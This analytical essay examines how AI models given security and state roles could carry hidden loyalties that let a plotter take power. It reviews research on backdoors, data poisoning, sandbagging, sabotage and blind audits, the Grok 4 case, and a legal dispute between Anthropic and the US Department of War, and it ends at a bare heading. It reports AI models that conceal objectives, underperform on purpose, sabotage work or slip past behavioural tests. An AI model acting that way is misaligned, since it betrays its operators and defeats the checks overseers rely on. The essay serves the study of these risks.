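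Each update gives someone a chance to tamper with the model. If every major update carried an independent 2 percent risk of tampering, the chance of at least one compromise over ten updates would be about 18 percent. A ruler could limit this risk by keeping a version he trusted. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a state becomes dependent on its supplier if it has no firm right to stay on a chosen version or return to an earlier one.

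### Three models in place of one

A ruler can also divide the posts among several providers. Suppose three companies each build a model independently, each model has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, and each runs a third of the posts. One compromised model gives a plotter 33 percent of the posts, less than the 40 percent he needs, so he needs at least two. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, and the chance that all three are is 0.02³, for a total of about 0.12 percent.

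The chance that at least one model is compromised, however, is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. A takeover is about 17 times less likely than with a single model, but the ruler is almost three times as likely to have a compromised model somewhere in his security services.

These figures hold only if the three models fail independently, but separately built models have much in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human ratings, and similar designs.

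*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree partly because some questions are hard for all of them, so whether they agree too much depends on the baseline a researcher chooses. A shared tendency to misjudge the future is also different from a shared hidden loyalty, which somebody would have to put there. A ruler can learn more from the forecasting results about honest mistakes, such as three agents all missing the same kind of tax fraud, than about betrayal.

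A single attack could still compromise all three models. An outsider might plant text on websites from which all three companies collect training data. If one cloud firm hosted all three models, an employee there might swap them for altered versions. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such an attack compromises all three, and that each model also has a separate 1 percent risk. Each model is then about 2 percent likely to be compromised. Compared with three independent 2 percent risks, the shared risk raises the chance that at least two models are compromised from 0.12 percent to about 1 percent, and lowers the chance that at least one is compromised from 5.9 to 3.9 percent.

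The protection could disappear completely if two of the three companies started from the same open-weight model and fine-tuned it differently. If the 2 percent risk lies in that original model, a single hidden fault would give a plotter control of two-thirds of the posts. The chance of a takeover would then be 2 percent again, as if the ruler had bought only one model.

Shared chips and data centres carry a somewhat different danger, because an operator who cuts the power can stop every guard at once without gaining command of them. Stopping the guards might be enough for rebels who have their own soldiers.

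### How many posts a plotter needs

Rulers have long divided their human forces similarly, for example by setting up a presidential guard or a militia alongside the army. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) studied this practice, called counterbalancing, across many countries and in sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who did it, but they were no less common, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. This resembles the arithmetic of the three models, though the cause may differ. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says counterbalancing can cause resentment in the armed forces and makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that she could not rule out that the extra attempts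 occurred because rulers who already faced a high risk of a coup were the ones who created new forces.

De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less because it makes plotting harder. A second and third AI model would likewise protect the ruler only if they fought the compromised one. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that 10 percent of systems might be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Cautious engineers might well build agents to do nothing in such a crisis, since inaction seems safest when it is unclear whom an armed agent should obey.

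The table shows how much this matters. Its last column assumes that 100 of the 1,000 posts are enough because the rest stand aside.

| Who fills the 1,000 posts | Chance of losing at least 400 | Chance of losing at least 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who decide independently | Practically zero | About 52% |
| Officers who react to a rumour in 2% of cases | 2% | About 6% |
| One model | 2% | 2% |
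| Three independent models | 0.12% | 5.9% |
| Three models with a 1% shared risk | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Three models, two of them with a common ancestor | 2% | 4.0% |

If a plotter needs 400 posts, three independent models are much safer for the ruler than one. But if he needs only 100, compromising any one of the three is enough, and the ruler would have been safer with a single provider. The 52 percent for independent officers overstates the risk of a coup, because a hundred officers who defect separately, with no plan or leader, are not yet a coup, while a hundred posts under one compromised model could all act on the same order.

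The number of posts a provider's models fill is a crude measure of the danger it poses. In Capozza's model, arms, command and closeness to the centre of power decide a coup, and extra numbers add nothing by themselves. The provider whose model ran the palace guard might be more dangerous than two others whose models ran the border posts, and dividing posts equally among providers would not change that.

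### Fewer people who could leak or refuse

A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. If thirty officers knew of one and each had an independent 5 percent chance of warning the ruler, he would have about a 79 percent chance of hearing about it. With three engineers, his chance would be about 14 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but a plot against a shared model may well need very few people, as the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt suggests.

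A smaller staff also leaves fewer people who can refuse an order from the ruler or from someone who has just replaced him. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after widespread dissatisfaction, because it needed the rest of society to cooperate. He thinks sufficiently capable AI systems might let a new ruler replace the people who would not cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states have served their populations reasonably well partly because they could not function without people's work, and that they would have less reason to do so if AI did that work.

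The builders could still leak or refuse, but they would be few enough for a ruler to watch, pay or threaten individually.

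## Hidden loyalties in AI models and how far a buyer can check for them

Nobody can tell a ruler who buys an AI model how likely it is that someone else can turn it against him. The 2 percent figure is invented. But he can test the model, and researchers have begun to measure how often tests find what someone has hidden in a model.

### What counts as a hidden loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret, or hidden, loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The research literature calls this actor the principal, but "beneficiary" is clearer here because the ruler who pays for the agent believes that he is its principal. The beneficiary might be a foreign government, a company, one of its executives or one of the ruler's own generals.

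These loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses what to do. A loyalty can be narrow in both respects. For example, a tax agent might give a low risk score to any return that contains one company's registration number, and otherwise behave normally. A loyalty can also activate widely but lead to only one fixed action. A procurement agent might look for a chance to help its beneficiary in every tender it handles, but only ever take a few points off a rival's score.

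A hidden loyalty can have a narrow trigger and still allow a wide choice of actions. For example, the agents that guard a palace might follow orders for years until the ruler declares a state of emergency, and then take whatever steps they judge best for the provider's owner. The trigger could also be wide. A ministry's general-purpose agent with this kind of loyalty would favour whichever option most helped a foreign government whenever it drafted decrees, sorted reports or recommended appointments.

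Researchers have shown they can produce the narrow kinds of hidden loyalty. According to the research agenda, it is still unknown whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its beneficiary.

The tax agent has what computer scientists call a backdoor, a hidden response to a set trigger. Some backdoor detection methods reconstruct the trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a hidden loyalty may have no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

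A singular loyalty, by contrast, is open. If a ruler openly orders his police agents to put his commands above the law, they are singularly loyal to him. Lamerton, following the report *AI-enabled coups*, lists singular and secret loyalties as separate risks. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, such as a directive in a developer's published rules, but hidden ones need technical solutions. An autocrat has usually weakened the press and the courts that could object to a singular loyalty, but he still has a strong personal interest in finding a hidden one.

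A hidden loyalty differs from accidental misalignment because someone intends it. Suppose engineers reward an AI tax agent for the number of cases it closes, and it learns to pursue poor taxpayers because they rarely appeal. The agent is misaligned but has no hidden loyalty, since nobody planned this behavior and it serves no particular person.

Ordinary bias, like that of a model trained on censored newspapers, is different because it shows all the time. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard even deliberate ideological bias as the least worrying form of tampering, since evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Removing it is harder, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

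### Three conditions for serious harm

A hidden loyalty can do serious harm only if someone can train it into a model as intended, the model can conceal it, and the model has the ability and access to act on it.

Training can go wrong in two ways. The model may not understand what the beneficiary wants, although this is probably no longer much of an obstacle for simple aims. It may also learn something broader than the trainer intended. Someone who wanted a model to favour one foreign leader could end up with one that praises dictators in general, which would soon attract attention. In an extreme case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence in unrelated conversations. The narrow loyalties that researchers have produced so far have mostly stayed within their intended limits, so this condition looks largely met for narrow loyalties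 but unproven for wide ones.

Concealment is the least settled of the three. A human sleeper agent can plot in silence and leave messages where nobody is watching, but many AI models write working notes before they answer, and whoever runs them can read the notes and close off private channels. This works only as long as the notes reflect what the model is doing, and more capable models may become harder to supervise. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and intelligence to scheme persistently for someone else, but they thought this might soon change, and such an assessment can go out of date within months.

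A ruler partly controls how capable his AI models are and what they can access. For a hidden loyalty to endanger the whole world, a model would probably have to persuade people better than any human can, control large numbers of machines, or do AI research well enough to pass its loyalty on to later models. A much less capable model could harm a ruler if it had the right access. If the software that sorts residents' complaints in Futian had a hidden loyalty, it could misdirect some letters. The same model could help to remove a ruler who let it draw up his guards' rosters or summarise his intelligence reports. A state that has replaced its officials with AI agents has already given them this kind of access.

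### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Users noticed Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions within two days of its release on 9 July 2025. The data scientist Jeremy Howard first documented them. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on several other disputed subjects.

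Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account to check whether the chatbot looks up Musk's views before answering, and seeing it do so on the first attempt. When he asked for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, the model searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

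The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reported that the system prompt contained no such instruction. By 13 July xAI had added a line to the prompt instructing Grok not to base its preferences on public statements by its developers, particularly Musk. xAI wrote there that the habit was undesirable in a "truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was coming.

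Two days later, xAI explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. It said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, its reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt again in response.

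If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 did not have a hidden loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody intended the behaviour. Outsiders could not tell this from the searches alone, since a deliberately trained preference might have produced the same ones. If models sometimes come to favour their makers by accident, a builder whose planted loyalty is discovered can claim that it was an accident too.

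Users noticed Grok's habit because they could see its searches and working notes, which might not appear in a ministry's logs. xAI first tried to fix it by changing Grok's instructions, which left the weights unchanged, so a customer who ran the same weights under a different prompt might well have seen the habit return.

### What each kind of check requires

There are five main ways to look for a hidden loyalty, and which ones a state can use depends on whether it rents the model or holds a copy of the weights.

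| Check | What it requires | A ruler who rents the model | A ruler who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the training data | The full collection, with records of where each part came from | No | Usually not, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the data |
| Testing behaviour | Permission to put many questions to the model | Yes, though the provider may see the tests | Yes, in private |
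| Studying the internals | The weights, suitable computers and specialists | No | Yes, if he can find the specialists |
| Monitoring in use | Logs, working notes and control over permissions | Partly | Yes, through his own administrators |
| Comparing providers | Several unrelated models, and people to settle disagreements | Yes, if several providers will serve him | Yes, if the models have no common ancestor |

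Inspecting the training data would be the most direct check, but there is an enormous amount of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic, an American AI developer, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Their illustrative frontier model is trained on about 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If 250 documents were also enough to plant a backdoor in that model, inspectors would be looking for about three tokens in every billion. Some harmful training material also looks innocent to anyone who reads it, so inspecting content is not enough by itself, according to the research agenda.

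A powerful customer might insist on seeing the training data before buying a model, but the provider could hand over a copy with any evidence of a hidden loyalty removed. To rule this out, the customer would want to repeat the training and compare the result with the model on offer. However, Banerjee and Aarne note that training the same model twice does not reliably produce the same weights. They call for research into repeatable training that outsiders could audit.

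Any customer can test an AI agent's behaviour, but the tests may miss a narrow loyalty. Suppose the loyalty affects one tax file in 10,000. Testers who run 1,000 files through the agent have about a 10 percent chance of including an affected one, and they would need about 30,000 files to raise that to 95 percent. They would also have to recognise the decision as strange. If the loyalty is triggered only by a phrase that the testers don't know, ordinary files may never set it off. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests of behaviour mostly missed a narrow loyalty to one politician in fairly small models, while inspection of the training data could reveal it.

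Loyalties that activate in many situations are much easier to test for. Testers can run the same file twice, changing only the name of the company's owner, and compare the decisions. Suppose the agent clears 50 percent of ordinary companies and 60 percent of those that belong to the provider's chief executive. With about 400 files in each version, testers would detect that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance in at least four tests out of five.

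Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in real use. A state has an advantage because it holds millions of real files and can build tests from them that look exactly like the job. Renting the model reduces this advantage, because the provider's staff may see what the state's testers are looking for.

With the weights, specialists can also study a model's internal workings. They record which patterns of activity appear as it processes a text, and try to work out what each pattern represents. The research agenda describes a fairly clear target: whether the model gives one person or organisation special influence over its actions, compared with similar ones. But a model also contains a great deal of ordinary knowledge about any head of state or famous businessman, which may be hard to separate from loyalty.

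A ministry that hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model can compare the model before and after the work. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* offers two methods for this and argues that earlier comparisons failed to isolate the unusual differences auditors want to find. Such a comparison could reveal something the contractor had added, but not a loyalty already in the original model, because both versions would contain it.

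Engineers can easily and reliably check whether a model is still the same by calculating its checksum, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the checksum of the running model with that of the approved version. A ruler with his own copy could use this to detect whether someone had swapped the model after testing. The comparison would not reveal a hidden loyalty that was already in the version he approved.

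Banerjee and Aarne also discuss AI control, a set of methods that assume the model may be compromised and try to limit what it can do. Staff log the model's actions, read its working notes, run it in an isolated system, and give it permission to do only narrow tasks. A state that hosts its own model can do all of this. According to the research agenda, good monitoring can confine a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions.

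Like Niu's remedies, control needs human staff, because somebody has to read the alerts and an agent limited to narrow tasks cannot replace a governor. A ruler could have a second AI model read the alerts, but if it came from the same provider, one disloyal engineer might have tampered with both. The research agenda therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools and the systems they evaluate from different sources.

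Buying models from several developers is the check that requires the least from a state's engineers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the American government could buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and have employees use each to check the others' work. Suppose three models assess 10,000 bids for contracts and disagree about 800 for innocent reasons. If a hidden loyalty in one model causes another ten disagreements, somebody has to review all 810 bids to find them, and a disagreement does not show which model is wrong. The ruler therefore needs independent human judges with enough expertise to settle the difficult cases.

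### What blind audits have found

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of such methods in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to deny having it, then gave it to four teams of auditors who did not know what the objective was. The model had learned to seek high scores from the automatic procedure that scores answers in training, even where the scoring was faulty, so the test did not involve a hidden loyalty to anyone.

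*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Auditors identified it after they found the training data that had planted it, and a ruler who buys a finished model seldom has that data. The exercise also provides little evidence about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier exercises of this kind had not included honest models designed to look suspicious.

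Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a harder exercise. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did worse on some tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks. A second team had up to 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and measure their internal activity. It identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbagging.

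In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models, and this time they got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

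Five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish an error rate, and poor performance is not the same as loyalty to someone. The exercise is still worrying for a ruler because Taylor and colleagues consider their set-up representative of a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. Most of the errors were also accusations against honest models, so a ruler who acted on such a report would discard three good systems and arrest the engineers who built them.

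To get results from many more models, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would usually not admit to. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each examination with ten guesses, and the examination counted as a success if any guess was right.

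The AI investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for reading the models' internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that work without the weights. This suggests that a ruler could not protect himself simply by obtaining the weights. Banerjee and Aarne are more optimistic, writing that methods that read a model's internals can often detect backdoors that tests of behaviour miss. They and Sheshadri and colleagues may both be right, because a backdoor is a narrower target than a general tendency, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well an AI investigator uses the tools, not a human specialist.

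The results varied greatly with how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A builder who wanted to deceive a customer would presumably train a model to be harder to check.

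Even these figures may overstate the investigator's ability. They cover all 14 behaviours, and some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. If a security chief brought the ruler ten theories about what was wrong with a model, and at most one or two could be true, the ruler would learn little about whether to trust it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They work at Anthropic and tested the company's own auditing procedure on five versions of one of its models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which versions had this training then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five correctly.

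The automated auditor alone had identified only one saboteur. It usually flagged the other two's sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into a report. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. A ruler with no human analysts left would have relied on the report and cleared two saboteurs.

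These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the audit shows that the procedure works in an easy case. They largely confined their sabotage to Anthropic's own work and to coding tasks that resembled it. Treutlein and colleagues think that auditors without examples of such work would have had trouble telling these models from the honest versions. A provider that tests a model on general questions could likewise miss a loyalty that appears only when the model works on a particular state's police files, so the state would have to run tests on those files itself.

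### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to catch than an accident

Developers worry at least as much about unintended misalignment as about planted loyalties, which are in some ways an easier problem. There are five arguments that they are easier, but most assume that the person looking works at the company that trained the model or has its cooperation. An autocrat who buys a finished model therefore cannot rely on all of them.

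Defenders may be able to learn to recognize tampering by reproducing it. A developer that understands how someone could plant a loyalty can plant one in a spare model, study the traces it leaves and look for them in other models. Accidental misalignment can't be studied this way because there is no procedure to copy. However, nobody has shown that these traces reliably reveal tampering, and the work takes roughly as much skill and computing power as the attacker has. A ruler with those resources might not have needed to buy the model. The attacker also has to check that the loyalty works, so some test for it must exist, but the test may depend on a secret that only the attacker knows.

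A developer can also search its employees' conversations with its AI systems for requests to help plant a hidden loyalty. Planting a sophisticated loyalty may well be too difficult for one engineer, in which case he would need AI systems to do much of the work and would have to tell them, in fairly plain language, what he wanted. People are easier to monitor in this way than a very capable AI. But the records belong to the provider, and a foreign company is unlikely to open them to an autocrat's investigators. Even inside the company, the search might fail if an executive had ordered the loyalty planted. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

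A ruler can also buy models from several independent companies and compare them without the providers' help. Someone who plants a loyalty in one company's model probably can't do the same at every other company, so a second model is likely to be free of it. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, could affect every company's models at once if alignment turns out to be very hard. The ruler also loses the benefit of comparison if one company's models become so much better than the rest that no other can check them, or if the models derive from the same earlier model.

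Attackers can also be caught and punished, while an accident has no culprit and may recur the next time the company trains a model. Once the company has dismissed the engineer responsible for an attack and revoked his access, it can train a replacement model with more confidence. The prospect of prison may deter others. An autocrat can threaten engineers in his own country with far worse, but he has no such power over those who work for a foreign provider. If a foreign intelligence service was behind the attack, it can recruit another agent after losing one.

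Severe punishment could also make the ruler less likely to hear about hidden loyalties, whether accidental or deliberate. An engineer who discovered that the palace's model had a habit like Grok 4's could not easily prove that it was an accident. If the penalty for treason is death, he may delete the evidence and say nothing, as frightened officials kept quiet under Zhao Gao.

The last argument is that few people are plausible beneficiaries. Unlike an accidental goal, which could be almost anything, a hidden loyalty serves somebody who had the means and the motive to plant it. For the American government, the most likely candidates are leaders of hostile states, high officials at home or in allied countries, and the heads of AI companies, perhaps 25 people in all. Including every insider with access to the training systems might expand the list to between 500 and 2,000. Testers can run paired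 files for each name. They can also pose as each candidate and see whether the model becomes more obedient, because a model that serves someone's changing wishes must have a way to recognise him. Posing would fail if the model recognised him by a password that the testers did not have.

An autocrat can use this method on a finished model, with his own list of names. The provider's owner and its home government belong near the top, given that the Swiss firm Crypto AG once sold many governments cipher machines that foreign intelligence services could read. If he tests 25 names on 20 kinds of decision, he makes 500 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 25 of them would look suspicious even if the model had no hidden loyalties. With 2,000 names, there would be about 2,000 false alarms. Testers can apply a stricter threshold and run more files, which is easy when the testing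 is automated, but they have to explain to the ruler why most of the early alarms were false.

The rest of an autocrat's list should include his generals, ministers, security chief and perhaps his sons, because regime insiders carried out two-thirds of the forced removals that Svolik counted. The ministry or intelligence service that runs the tests will answer to one of these men. He can leave his own name off the list, and the ruler would need someone else who understood the tests to notice the omission.

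## Open refusals by domestic AI companies

A company can openly refuse a ruler by writing limits into its contract or by training its model to decline certain work. Unlike a builder's hidden loyalty, this doesn't depend on the ruler failing to notice it. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a regime, but a company's refusal may achieve very little if the ruler can buy a similar model elsewhere.

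### When a refusal has force

An open refusal puts pressure on a ruler if he needs the system, if replacing it would be slow or costly, and if the company can survive whatever he does to punish it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's AI system is worth 100 to a ruler under the company's restrictions, and that the uses it forbids would add 15. A rival offers a slightly weaker system, worth 90 for the same permitted uses, but without restrictions, so its total value to him is 105. If he would lose 20 through delays and failed operations while switching, he would end up with 85, so he does better to accept the restrictions. If he would lose only 3, he would end up with 102, so he switches.

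He could also force the company to drop its restrictions. That would give him 115, minus whatever he loses by using force. If he loses less than 15, he is better off using force than accepting the restrictions, even if no rival exists. A company's leverage therefore depends on how much he would lose by coercing it, as well as on how good its product is.

The best-documented test of these conditions is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The United States has independent courts, a free press and a large private market for AI, so the dispute shows roughly how much an open refusal can achieve when conditions favour the company.

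### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

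In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Better engineering might one day make Claude reliable enough, but it would also make the surveillance problem more serious.

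The department also worried about its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it. A commander could still reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation.

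On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Hegseth may simply have been using any threat available to frighten the company. He never invoked the Act.

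### The orders of 27 February

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

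A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed him to impose this wider boycott. By then the Treasury, the State Department and others had already begun to drop Claude.

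The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The six-month phase-out is good evidence that the department needed Claude in the short term. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This need met the first condition for leverage, but only until the department could switch. Anthropic could hardly use those months to bargain, because Trump had threatened to punish it if it was unhelpful.

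### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the presidential order, Hegseth's order and one of the designations. The injunction neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to another provider. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

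In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond, and misused the supply-chain law. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to it. The department kept its label, and in early September Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

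On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The table compares the two rulings.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
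| Could Anthropic alter or disable a delivered model? | No, and the government no longer disputed this | The government had dropped the claim, and the majority did not rely on it |
| Was it reasonable to fear interference? | No, because the department had no concrete basis for suspecting sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could change later versions |
| Why did the department act? | To make an example of a critic | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
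| Result | Struck down that designation | Upheld that designation, 2–1 |

The courts ruled differently largely because they applied different statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the law before them did not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic probably acted with "noble intentions". But the two courts also disagreed about whether the department was punishing speech or reacting to a refused contract term, which the wording of the statutes doesn't settle.

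### Could Anthropic interfere, and was it reasonable to fear that it would?

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But according to the evidence before Judge Lin, once Anthropic hands the model over to the department or a contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what the department types into it. Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they allow it into use.

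This evidence came from Anthropic's own employees, and no independent engineer examined the systems for the court. But the government offered nothing to rebut it, though it had the access to do so if the evidence was false. The government eventually dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a later version before delivering it.

That fear is harder to dismiss. Lin noted that the department tested each model with realistic tasks, and that the government had given her no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Research on hidden behaviours might have provided some, since such tests can easily miss a narrow loyalty. The department could refuse to install a new version, but it could not be sure that a version it accepted had no hidden loyalty.

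The same is true of any other provider, as Lin pointed out. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic in particular, and in Lin's view the evidence for that came down to the company's questions and public criticism. On this view, the department would run the same technical risk if it replaced Anthropic with a friendlier supplier. It may be reasonable for the department to look for a friendly supplier, but a disloyal one would also take care to appear friendly.

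The majority in Washington required much less. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for them that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, though they also cited times when Claude had refused government requests. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department thought its contract allowed. He counted the model's existing restrictions as manipulation under the statute, which made the risk "a certainty".

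Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Its summary says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this must be a mistake, since that was the majority's view. If she argued that Anthropic did not meet it, she was accepting the company's central argument that Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage, malicious code and compromised foreign technology, and that a supplier who openly says what its product will refuse to do poses none of these.

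The majority's reading could apply to many other companies, since a developer that trains a model to refuse some requests also "manipulates" it in this sense. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the law against other domestic providers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

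Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

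### What the department did instead

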